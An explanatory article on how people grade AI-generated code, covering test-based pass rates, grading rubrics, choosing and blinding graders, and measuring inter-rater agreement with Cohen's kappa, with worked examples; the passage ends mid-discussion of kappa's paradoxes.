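# Inter-rater agreement and pairwise grading in human evaluation of AI-generated code

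## What human graders of AI-generated code are asked to decide

In human evaluation of AI-generated code, people (usually software developers) judge programs that a language model wrote. Evaluators use human graders when automated tests cannot settle whether a program is correct or good enough to use. One person's verdict can be careless or eccentric, so in many studies a second person judges the same program, and the evaluators measure how often the two match, which is called inter-rater agreement. In other studies, graders see two programs and choose the better one. Both kinds of results are used to support claims about how well a model can program, and those claims depend heavily on what the graders were asked to decide.

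### A function that passes its tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example short enough to read in full. The request was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. In outline, ChatGPT wrote this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
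    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The function finds the elements two lists share and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list. Python does not guarantee the order of a set. In the standard interpreter, a small set of whole numbers below eight happens to come out in ascending order, so the function correctly returns [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. It passed every test that came with the problem, but when given [6, 8, 1] for both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

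Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about this function. One runs the tests, tries another pair of short lists, sees sorted output and passes it. The other reads the last line, remembers that sets have no order, and fails it.

A *task* is one programming problem or issue that a model has to solve, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks. A *grader* is a person (or, where stated, a model) who judges a program. The *pass rate* is the share of generated programs judged acceptable under a stated rule. In larger tasks, the program is usually a *patch*, a change to an existing code base. The *reference patch* is the human-written change that originally resolved the issue.

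### How tests produce a pass rate

The function above is an answer to a task from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem comes with unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program counts as correct if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues preferred this rule to measuring textual similarity to a reference solution because they found that wrong programs often scored higher on similarity than right ones. They reported results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a task passes its tests, averaged over the tasks.

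SWE-bench applies the same idea to real software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and a widely used subset, SWE-bench Verified, keeps 500 that developers screened by hand. For each patch, the benchmark runs at least one test that failed before the original fix and should now pass. It also runs any tests that passed before the fix and should still pass. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose patches pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) starts from the published patches of the tool CodeStory, which had passed on 311 of the 500 tasks, or 62.2%.

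Passing tests does not establish that code is correct. Researchers in program repair call a patch "plausible" when it passes a particular set of tests, and "correct" only when it meets the requirement over the whole range of intended use. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction throughout *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies. Any finite set of tests samples only some of the intended uses, and the expected outputs can be wrong. A test suite can therefore accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SWEPatchTest*.

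There is a lot of evidence that tests accept faulty code. When Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, pass@k scores fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models that had ranked below ChatGPT moved above it. On SWE-bench Verified, *UTBoost* (2025) used additional tests to show that 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. All 584 came from 26 tasks with known gaps in their tests, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark.

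*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and a larger figure, finding that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks (34.4%) violated a requirement. A language-model agent compared each passing program with its task's written requirements and wrote tests for suspected gaps. The researchers kept a new test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it, and a second agent then checked that the task required the tested behavior. Counting the violations as failures lowers the pass rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. Anyone can rerun the tests, but a model judged what each task required. The audit covered only passing attempts, so it could lower the pass rate but not raise it.

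When tests reject correct code, the cause tends to be a mismatch between the request and the tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a task that asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. From January 1 to January 10, that makes ten dates, but the test subtracts one date from the other and expects nine. Two models reasoned carefully, produced ten, and failed. A program that wrongly returned nine would have passed, so one bad test can both reject correct code and accept incorrect code. Two OpenAI audits, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found many tests that enforce details missing from the task description.

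Adding tests does not necessarily fix this. Wu and colleagues report that the developers of SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, checked the tests they had added and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, at least one new test depended on particular behavior of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, which could have rejected a valid patch that took a different approach. A human grader can at least check whether the expected output follows from the request.

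### Which question the grader answers

"Is this code good?" is really several questions, and the same patch can get different answers to them.

A program can meet the request and still be incorrect, so a grader's verdict can depend on which of the two they are asked to judge. One SWE-bench task concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point caused a crash with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the reported crash and the tests passed, but the program now also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, for which the reference patch still raises the error. A grader could reasonably pass the patch if asked whether it resolves the reported crash, but should fail it if asked whether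 the resulting program is correct. Wang and colleagues judged it incorrect. Half of the 22 patches they judged incorrect on manual inspection likewise met the request but broke something else.

Some requests don't fully specify what the code should do. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, points out that a request for the volume of a sphere does not specify how to handle a negative radius, and a request for the smallest number in a list does not specify whether the function may reorder the list. Mitsui built 40 tasks with one such open choice each, along with two reference programs per task that differed only in that choice. Of 600 test suites that models wrote for these tasks, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two programs, so passing one of those suites does not show which option a program implements. A grader who notices the choice still has to decide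 how to judge it, and another grader may decide differently without either being wrong.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) compared two sets of tests written blind, which gave the same status in 92.8% of assessments. The 92 disagreements were concentrated where a review comment didn't fully specify what the reviewer wanted. In one case, the test writers disagreed about whether a "dotted domain" in a comment about email addresses could end in a dot.

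Graders sometimes cannot tell whether a patch is correct, even after careful inspection. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. They checked each one against the issue text, the test results and the reference, and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. If "pass" and "fail" had been the only options, they would have had to guess on those 51.

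Maintainability is a separate question of whether other developers can read the code and change it later. Tests hardly measure it. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) suggests that even project maintainers let some of these problems through. In that study, maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-generated pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that flags style problems and likely errors, though they often removed old warnings too.

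The question "Would a maintainer merge this?" covers correctness, style and fit with the project all at once, which makes it seem the most practical question but also makes it the hardest to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower. A merge is therefore weaker evidence that a fix works than that a maintainer accepted it.

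Finally, a grader may have to choose the better of two programs. This avoids the problem of where to draw the line for "acceptable", but the choice doesn't show whether either program is acceptable, and even the better one may be unusable.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Researchers use "pairwise" both for two people grading one program and for one person comparing two programs. In *double grading*, two graders judge the same program independently. In *side-by-side comparison*, one grader sees two programs for the same task and says which is better. Double grading of 50 programs gives 100 verdicts, two per program. Side-by-side comparison of 50 pairs gives 50 preferences over 100 programs, but these preferences alone don't give a pass rate. A study can combine the designs by having two graders independently make the same side-by-side comparison.

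Double grading requires independent judgments. In the inspection of 77 patches, one author judged each patch and discussed the ambiguous ones with a colleague until they reached consensus. This is a sensible way to get labels, but it is not double grading and doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed. A study by Le and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues include in their audit, does measure agreement. In that study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgments per patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%).

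### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is how closely graders' judgments match each other, and *accuracy* is how closely they match the truth. High agreement is often a sign of accuracy, but the two can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose two graders independently judge four programs for the common-elements task, and both happen to try each program only on short lists of numbers below eight.

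| Program | First grader | Second grader | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts, then returns the list | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| B: sorts, then converts to a set and back | Pass | Pass | Unacceptable |
| C: leaves duplicates in the result | Fail | Fail | Unacceptable |
| D: never sorts, returns the set as a list | Pass | Pass | Unacceptable |

The graders agree on all four programs, but both are wrong about B and D. Each is therefore 50% accurate, and they report a pass rate of 75% when the true rate is 25%. They made the same mistakes independently because they shared a blind spot, so adding a third grader with the same habits would not help.

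Disagreement between graders is more informative than agreement in one respect, because it sets a minimum number of wrong verdicts. If a program really is either acceptable or unacceptable and two graders give opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If two graders disagree on ten of 100 programs, at least ten of their 200 verdicts are therefore wrong. The number could be higher, because both graders could be wrong on any of the other 90 programs.

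Somebody also had to assign the labels that the table treats as "the truth", and such labels can be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a check of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct. Newly generated tests flagged 16 of them, and closer analysis showed that ten had been mislabeled and six were false alarms. The accuracy a study reports is therefore agreement with the best labels available.

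### Grading error and sampling error

A pass rate can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. *Grading error* is a wrong verdict on a program. *Sampling error* arises because graders usually see only some of the programs, which may be better or worse than the rest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 generated programs are acceptable. A flawless grader who checks 50 at random should find about 30 acceptable ones, but could easily find 27 or 33 by chance. Checking more programs reduces sampling error, and checking all 1,000 removes it, but neither helps if a grader always overlooks the ordering bug. Studies therefore need a separate remedy for each error. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) adjusts for noise in maintainers' verdicts separately from its confidence intervals.

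Researchers usually express sampling error as a *confidence interval*, a range around the measured value. If they drew many fresh samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The usual calculation assumes the graders' verdicts are correct, so the interval can be narrow even when mistaken verdicts have made the measured value wrong.

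*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured how often six language-model reviewers rejected correct programs. Under the plainest prompt, the rate was 10.6% (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 12.9%). The researchers then rechecked the labels, removed "correct" programs that turned out to be defective, and reinstated some that had been wrongly excluded. The rate dropped to 3.7%, far below the original interval, because many of the rejections counted as reviewer mistakes were of defective programs.

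## Writing the grading rule and choosing two graders

Much grading error comes from graders starting with different ideas of what counts as a pass. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the paper's authors, all at Google, each wrote their own requirements for fixing five bugs and then judged the same 52 machine-generated patches as valid or invalid. They had all read the same bug reports and reference patches, but their verdicts had a kappa of only 0.31. Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

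Each of the three then judged the patches again using a colleague's requirements. When two people worked from the same requirements, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84, compared with 0.19 to 0.39 when each used their own. It was also higher than the kappa between one person's verdicts under two different sets of requirements, which was 0.35 to 0.49.

A *grading rule*, or rubric, is a set of requirements with instructions for applying them. A sound order is to name the claim that the grades must support, define a pass, choose a scale, write examples, and then state what evidence graders may use. The evaluators then try the rule out, revise it, freeze it, and grade programs that were not used to write it.

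### From the claim to the scale

The first step is to choose the claim that the grades will support, because most of the later choices depend on it. "The code is correct" and "a customer could use this as delivered" need different grading rules, and grades collected for one claim don't support the other.

If the claim is a pass rate, the simplest scale is pass or fail, but a graded scale also records which programs are partly acceptable. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) used three levels to grade Linux kernel patches that stopped a crash. A patch was "plausible" if it did the same thing as the reference patch, "helpful" if it changed the right functions without properly fixing the cause, and "wrong" if it had little in common with the reference. Of 31 patches, 10 were plausible, 7 helpful and 14 wrong. The pass rate is 32% if only the top level counts and 55% if the top two do, so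 evaluators who use a graded scale should choose the cut-off before they see the grades.

Either scale needs a "cannot tell" option with its own definition. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated records of coding agents at work, and many of their disagreements were about whether something had not happened or the record did not show either way.

Broad criteria are easier to apply when the rule splits them into items that a grader can check one at a time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used such items with three language models as judges and attributes the judges' high agreement (kappa 0.74 to 0.84) to the items.

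Anchor examples show graders what each level of a scale looks like. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) gives a code fragment for each end of its scales. For modularity, one fragment has separate functions for loading and saving, and the other has a single function that does both. The most useful anchors fall just on either side of the line between pass and fail. Examples from the ends of a scale are easy to write, but they help less because graders rarely disagree there.

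### A rule for a bill-splitting page

Suppose an evaluator has 200 web pages that a model wrote in response to this request: "Build a one-page web app that splits a restaurant bill equally. The user enters the total and the number of people, and the page shows what each person pays. The amounts must add up to the total." The evaluator might grade them with the following rule, invented for this example.

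1. The grades will show what share of the pages work as delivered for ordinary restaurant bills.
2. Open the page in the current version of Chrome. Fail it if it doesn't load or if an error stops you from entering a bill.
3. Try $30.00 for three people, $10.00 for three and $0.05 for two, then any other bills you like, up to $10,000 and 20 people. Fail the page if the shares don't add up exactly to the total, or if any two shares differ by more than one cent.
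4. Enter zero people. An error message, a disabled button or an empty result is acceptable. An amount, "Infinity" or "NaN" is a fail.
5. Ignore the page's appearance, who pays an extra cent, and any added features that don't get in the way.
6. You may read the code to find inputs worth trying, but fail a page only for something you have seen it do. Don't use an AI assistant or discuss the page with anyone.
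7. Answer "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". For a fail, write down the input and the result. If you are still undecided after ten minutes, answer "cannot tell".

The anchors all use the $10.00 bill for three people.

| What the page shows | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33, in plain unstyled text | Pass | The shares add up, and appearance doesn't count |
| $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34 | Pass | Anyone may pay the extra cent |
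| $3.33 each | Fail | The shares add up to $9.99 |
| $3.34 each, marked "rounded up" | Fail | The shares add up to $10.02 |

Items 4 and 5 state what the page should do when there are zero people and who pays the extra cent, neither of which the request specifies.

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rule similar to this one for small web applications. Five graders chose projects from GitHub for a benchmark. A grader accepted a project only if it ran in Chrome without major errors, its features worked when the grader tried them, and someone could evaluate it in about five minutes. People had written those projects, but the first two checks suit AI-generated pages equally well.

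### What graders may use as evidence

Reading code and running it reveal different faults. A grader who only runs the common-elements function on short lists of small numbers will miss its ordering bug, and one who only reads a web page's code may not notice that a button does nothing. The bill-splitting rule lets graders do both, but they must base every fail on observed behavior so that someone else can easily check the verdict. To support a claim about maintainability, the rule would also have to count what graders find by reading the code.

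Reference patches need more care, because graders may start to treat the reference as the only right answer. Shi and colleagues had a language model draft grading rules for 50 bugs, using each bug's description and reference patch. Engineers revised 44 of the drafts. In 10, they loosened requirements that would have accepted only fixes resembling the reference, and in 31 they deleted requirements that a correct fix need not meet, such as "changes must be minimal". If a rule includes a reference, graders should therefore be told that the reference is one acceptable solution.

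Graders should also record what decided each verdict. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), judges decided whether an AI code review had raised a concern that human reviewers had raised, and could answer yes only if they quoted the passage that raised it. For borderline cases, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) defaults to the lower score unless there is explicit evidence for the higher one. Such a default makes graders more consistent but also lowers scores, so evaluators should report it with the result.

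### Piloting the rule and freezing it

In a pilot, the graders independently apply the draft rule to a small set of programs and then discuss every disagreement. The E2EDev graders started with ten projects, weren't allowed to communicate while grading, and had a kappa of 0.47. They then clarified the criteria they had read differently, and their kappa in the next round was 0.83, above their target of 0.8.

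In a pilot of the bill-splitting rule, two graders might disagree about a page that shows "$3.33 each, one cent left over". One passes it because the diners can see what is missing, and the other fails it because the three shares add up to $9.99. The evaluator might decide that the request requires the shares themselves to add up to the full bill, and add this page to the anchors as a fail.

Graders can still disagree after a rule has been reworded. In a larger set of 115 patches, Shi and colleagues had three people judge each patch under a shared, revised rule, and they disagreed on 34. In 15 of those cases, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rule. Nine disagreements were about unnecessary changes, eight came from unclear or conflicting wording, and only two were about whether the code worked. A checklist that graders must fill in could help with the overlooked requirements. Whoever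 writes the rule needs to settle the disputes over unnecessary changes.

The rule should stay fixed once the pilot is over. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), which classified software-engineering research papers, froze its definitions and its rules for borderline cases before producing the final labels. The final programs should also be new to the graders, because the graders may remember what they agreed about the pilot programs and because the rule fits those programs unusually well. When Shi and colleagues gave their improved rules to three newcomers, kappa was 0.66, but the newcomers judged the same 52 patches whose disputes had shaped the rules. That result shows that other people can apply the rules, but it is weaker evidence of how well the rules work on new bugs.

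If evaluators change the rule halfway through, "pass" means different things for the earlier and later programs. Possible signs are a pass rate that jumps partway through the grading, or a published rule with a clause that seems written for one odd program. The remedy is to regrade the earlier programs under the new rule and report the change. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.60, or 90% raw agreement where nearly every item fell into one category. Four of its eight categories fell short in the first round, so the researchers amended the definitions, labeled again, and published the results of both rounds.

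### The same graders, two levels of agreement

A pilot should measure agreement separately for each question, as a study of program repair illustrates. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix Java bugs and to show how well they understood each one, for example by predicting which lines of code would run or by writing a new test that exposed the bug. Two of the authors, with three to five years of Java experience, independently labeled what had gone wrong in a sample of 812 outputs.

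The graders' kappa was 0.82 for errors in the final patches, which the paper calls "repair hallucinations", and 0.49 for errors in the supporting work. They calculated both figures before meeting to resolve their differences.

The same graders assigned both kinds of label, so a difference in skill between teams can't explain the gap. A likely explanation is that the second kind of label left more room for interpretation. For a patch, the graders could look at the developers' own fix and any failing tests. For a wrong prediction about which lines would run, a recording of the execution showed which lines were wrong, but the graders had to decide what kind of code had caused the mistake, and more than one answer could be reasonable. The study didn't test this explanation, and the mix of labels can also affect kappa.

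The agreement figure of 0.82 supports the paper's labels for patches but not its labels for the supporting work. Likewise, an evaluator who added "Is the page easy to use?" to the bill-splitting rule would need a new agreement figure for that question.

### Choosing the graders

Graders need to know enough to recognize a wrong program, and how much they need to know depends on the task. Any careful programmer can check a bill-splitting page. Large projects are much harder to check. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) graded patches by hand only for a set of small, self-contained problems, partly because judging patches to real projects can require deep knowledge of the project or a lot of time.

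Job titles and years of experience don't guarantee careful grading. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. Because comments had been optional, engineers who left none may still have noticed the bugs, but their silence would be a poor basis for a verdict.

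A qualification test is a better guide, and the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had to pass one. Candidates grade programs for which the evaluators already know the correct verdict, including some borderline ones. About half the programs should be acceptable, so that a candidate who accepts every program scores only about 50%. Someone who guesses at random has a 5.5% chance of passing a ten-program test with a pass mark of eight, and a longer test reduces that chance.

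### Keeping the two verdicts independent

The two graders shouldn't see each other's verdicts or notes until both have finished. Earlier exposure to results or examples can also affect their verdicts, so it is worth disclosing. *CUA-SWE* reports that its second reviewer had seen summaries of earlier results and some of the calibration examples, but none of the first reviewer's new annotations.

Graders also shouldn't know which model wrote a program or, where possible, whether a model wrote it. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers admitted to a bias about supposedly computer-generated code, which people had actually written, and defended the bias by calling the code too complex and less understandable.

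This bias may be fading where AI use is routine. In a study of Microsoft engineers, Butler and colleagues randomly varied whether each piece of code came with a note that its author had used AI, and found no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. Almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. An earlier study at a large Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, with the penalty coming from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the note, which was part of a short message accompanying the code.

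The author's job title did affect ratings, with engineers scoring identical code higher for quality, readability and security when the author was supposedly a "Principal" engineer rather than a "Level 1" engineer. I expect a model's name to act more like a job title than a note about AI use, because graders can infer from it how good the author is supposed to be.

The study didn't test how model names affect grading, but hiding them takes little effort. Evaluators can remove them from comments, file headers and commit messages, though a grader who knows a model's style may still recognize its code.

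Each grader should see the programs in a different random order. If someone grades all of one model's programs on Monday and all of another's on Friday, any change in their strictness during the week looks like a difference between the models. Time limits should be based on the pilot. Hard programs take longer to grade, so a tight limit makes graders guess on the programs where a second opinion is most useful.

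### How many programs to grade twice

If there are too many programs to grade them all twice, evaluators can double-grade a random sample and divide the rest between them. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two people practiced on 20 pieces of AI-written feedback, independently graded a random 20% of the full set, and split the rest at random. The E2EDev graders double-graded 10% of 158 projects, or about 16.

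Sixteen programs is a very small sample. Two graders who disagree on one program in ten would still show perfect agreement on a random 16 about 19% of the time. With 50 programs, that chance falls to about 0.5%. For the 200 bill-splitting pages, double-grading 50 would bring the total to 250 verdicts. The graders shouldn't know which pages those are, because they may grade them more carefully.

### Does shared AI feedback improve grading?

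Some researchers use AI to help graders interpret a rule the same way. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (AI-SQE workshop at the ICSE software-engineering conference, 2026) collected over 2,400 ratings of AI-generated code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift. Graders rated qualities such as readability, modularity and style, either unaided or with AI feedback based on the rubric. With feedback, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the ratings rise and fall together, increased by up to 0.19, with the largest gains in Python and Swift. The paper concludes that the feedback cleared up ambiguities in the guidelines while preserving genuine differences of judgment.

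That may be right, but the increase in agreement can't establish it. Two graders who receive the same feedback will also agree more if they both simply follow it. If the feedback on a bill-splitting page wrongly approved "$3.33 each", both graders could pass a page that should fail.

Studies of other labeling tasks indicate that AI suggestions may sway graders. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes of conversation excerpts, and some of them saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and significantly changed which labels they chose. Models also scored better against the assisted labels. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labeling videos agreed with each other more when they had AI suggestions (0.67 against 0.62 on an index of agreement).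 According to the paper, this could reflect either less random variation or a pull toward the model's answers. Both tasks were more subjective than checking whether a program works, but judging readability and style is subjective too.

Cronbach's alpha can also be a perfect 1 when two graders never give the same score, for example when one gives three programs 2, 3 and 4 points and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5. The workshop paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between readability and understandability and treats it as a sign of coherent ratings, but it could equally mean that graders had stopped treating the two as separate questions.

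A direct test would be to give graders programs with known defects and check whether those who receive AI feedback catch more of them. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to use AI feedback in training graders and withdraw it before measuring agreement.

### When an agreement figure isn't independent

Graders who discuss a program before recording their verdicts will usually agree, even if they disagreed at first. Perfect agreement on a question that requires judgment is therefore a warning sign. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, reports a kappa of 1.00 for 15 free-text fields and discloses that reviewers entered the wording by consensus. For the survey's main category, which reviewers judged separately, kappa was 0.87.

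A second grader who only checks the first one's verdicts creates a similar problem, because it is easier to approve a plausible verdict than to reach one from scratch. This may be happening if the second grader almost never overturns a verdict or spends far less time on each program. In a later stage of E2EDev, a senior "Gold Checker" reviewed the other annotators' work on requirements and tests. If kappa was too low, the annotators received feedback and tried again. A kappa reached by repeating the work until it passes a threshold is weak evidence of how well people agree independently. The team's later audit is better evidence. Ten evaluators, five of them new, blindly reviewed 100 finished test cases and reached a kappa of 0.81.

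### Authors who grade their own systems

Researchers often grade the output of the system they are presenting. They know the task well, but they also have an interest in the result. In the study mentioned earlier, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) tested how far such grading can be trusted by having 35 professional developers assess 189 patches. The patches came from eight repair tools that predate today's language models. Three research groups had already labeled them, grading patches from both their own tools and competing ones.

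The developers saw each patch next to the reference patch, with the source files and the failing tests. They judged whether the two patches were equivalent in meaning by answering "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". All five developers agreed on 118 patches, and the research groups' labels matched theirs on 105 of these (89.0%). The labels matched the majority verdict on 88.8% of the 187 patches that had one.

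| Majority of developers | Research groups: correct | Research groups: incorrect | Research groups: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (35) | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect (152) | 10 | 133 | 9 |

The groups accepted ten patches that the developers rejected, and rejected only two that the developers accepted, so they counted 43 of the 187 patches as correct (23.0%), while the developers counted 35 (18.7%). The difference fits a bias in favor of the tools, but it doesn't prove one, because the figures don't separate each group's own tool from its competitors'.

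One disputed patch concerned a stopwatch. The reference patch recorded the stopping time only if the watch was running, while the generated patch recorded it only if no stopping time had been set. The two conditions can easily coincide, and one research group labeled the patch correct, but the developers judged it incorrect.

The developers made mistakes too. Le and colleagues asked 11 who had disagreed with a majority to look again, without telling them they had been outvoted. Of the eight who replied, five switched to the majority's answer. Wu and colleagues add that none of the developers maintained the projects, so they could all agree and still be wrong about what the maintainers intended.

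Later work supports the case for outside checks. The ten mislabeled patches mentioned earlier come from *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* by Ye et al. (2019), who generated random tests from the reference patches and ran them on the output of 14 repair systems. The patches' own authors had mislabeled all ten. The reference patch was also an imperfect standard, so a difference from it needs a closer look before it counts as an error.

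The "unknown" labels account for seven of the 13 mismatches on the patches where the developers were unanimous, and the developers judged all seven patches incorrect. Leaving such patches out of a study can make a tool look better than it is. *Decided or Open?* (2026) reports finding no evaluation of program repair that states whether its ranking of tools depends on unlabeled patches.

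## Measuring agreement on pass or fail

When two graders independently pass or fail the same program, there are four possible outcomes: both pass it, both fail it, only the first passes it, or only the second does. Counting the programs with each outcome gives a two-by-two table, and the usual measures of agreement are all calculated from its four counts.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the whole table for a large set of verdicts in *DiagEval*. They needed human labels to check AI agents that test software by clicking through it. Two test engineers independently judged 662 test cases on software that a commercial AI system had generated. A case passed if the software did what the test required.

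| | Second engineer: pass | Second engineer: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: pass | 520 | 27 | 547 |
| First engineer: fail | 24 | 91 | 115 |
| Total | 544 | 118 | 662 |

### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

*Observed agreement* is the share of programs on which two graders give the same verdict. The engineers agreed on 520 + 91 = 611 of the 662 cases, or 0.923.

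This figure is hard to interpret alone because both engineers passed more than 80% of the cases, so they would have agreed on many of them by chance. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), a review of agreement measures, calls raw agreement "clearly inadequate" for this reason.

*Chance agreement* is the agreement expected if two graders kept their own pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. The first engineer passed 82.6% of the cases and the second 82.2%. With random verdicts at those rates, both engineers would have passed about 0.826 × 0.822 = 0.679 of the cases, and both would have failed about 0.174 × 0.178 = 0.031. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.710.

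*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.923 − 0.710) / (1 − 0.710) = 0.734

The same calculation can be done with counts of cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 470 of the 662 cases. The engineers agreed on 611, which is 141 more than expected by chance, while perfect agreement would have been 192 more. Dividing 141 by 192 gives 0.734 again.

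Kappa is negative when graders agree less often than chance would predict. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but their verdicts were independent, and it doesn't imply that anyone was guessing. A test of association such as chi-square can't replace kappa, because two graders who always gave opposite verdicts would be perfectly associated.

### Agreement on passes and on failures

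Kappa combines agreement on passes with agreement on failures, and it is useful to see the two separately. The engineers gave 1,091 pass verdicts between them, and 1,040 of these were on cases that both passed. Agreement on passes is therefore 0.953, so when one engineer passed a case, the other usually did too. Of their 233 fail verdicts, 182 were on cases that both failed, so agreement on failures is lower, at 0.781.

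With these pass rates, chance alone would give agreement of about 0.82 on passes and 0.18 on failures. The observed 0.781 on failures is much further above chance than the 0.953 on passes, so the higher figure for passes doesn't show that the engineers were better at recognizing working software than broken software. However, the other engineer disagreed with more than a fifth of the fail verdicts, which matters to anyone using the labels to study failures.

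The 662 cases are also not independent, because several can belong to one generated project. If a project's main page never loads, both engineers will mark every case that depends on it as failed, so one easy observation adds several agreements to the table.

The table also covers more cases than the paper's main results. Hong and colleagues removed cases where the deployed software had failed completely, set 41 others aside for a pilot, and tested their method on 429. Complete failures are easy to recognize, so agreement on those 429 cases could be lower than 0.734.

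### When one grader is stricter

The two cells where the graders disagree show whether one is stricter. In the DiagEval table, the first engineer alone failed 24 cases and the second alone failed 27. If they were equally strict, each of these 51 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 27 to 24 would be common by chance.

Kappa does not reliably show when one grader is stricter than another. Suppose two graders judge 100 programs. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and disagree on 20. If each grader passes 10 of those 20, both have a pass rate of 80% and kappa is 0.38. If the first grader passes all 20 and the second fails them all, their pass rates are 90% and 70%, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.41, because graders with different pass rates would agree less often by chance. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as one of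 two paradoxes of kappa.

In the one-sided version, 0.41 is the highest kappa possible with those pass rates, because a grader who passes 90 programs and one who passes 70 must disagree on at least 20. They disagree only because one grader is stricter. Usually this is because they read one requirement differently, and the evaluators can find out which by reviewing the 20 programs. Disagreements that are evenly split between the two directions are more likely to come from oversights, which clearer wording won't fix.

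### The same agreement, very different kappas

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox causes more trouble in practice. In each row below, two graders agree on 90 of 100 programs, and each passes five that the other fails.

| Both pass | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0 |

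As the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, chance agreement also rises, so the ten disagreements make up a growing share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Eventually chance agreement slightly exceeds observed agreement, and kappa becomes negative.

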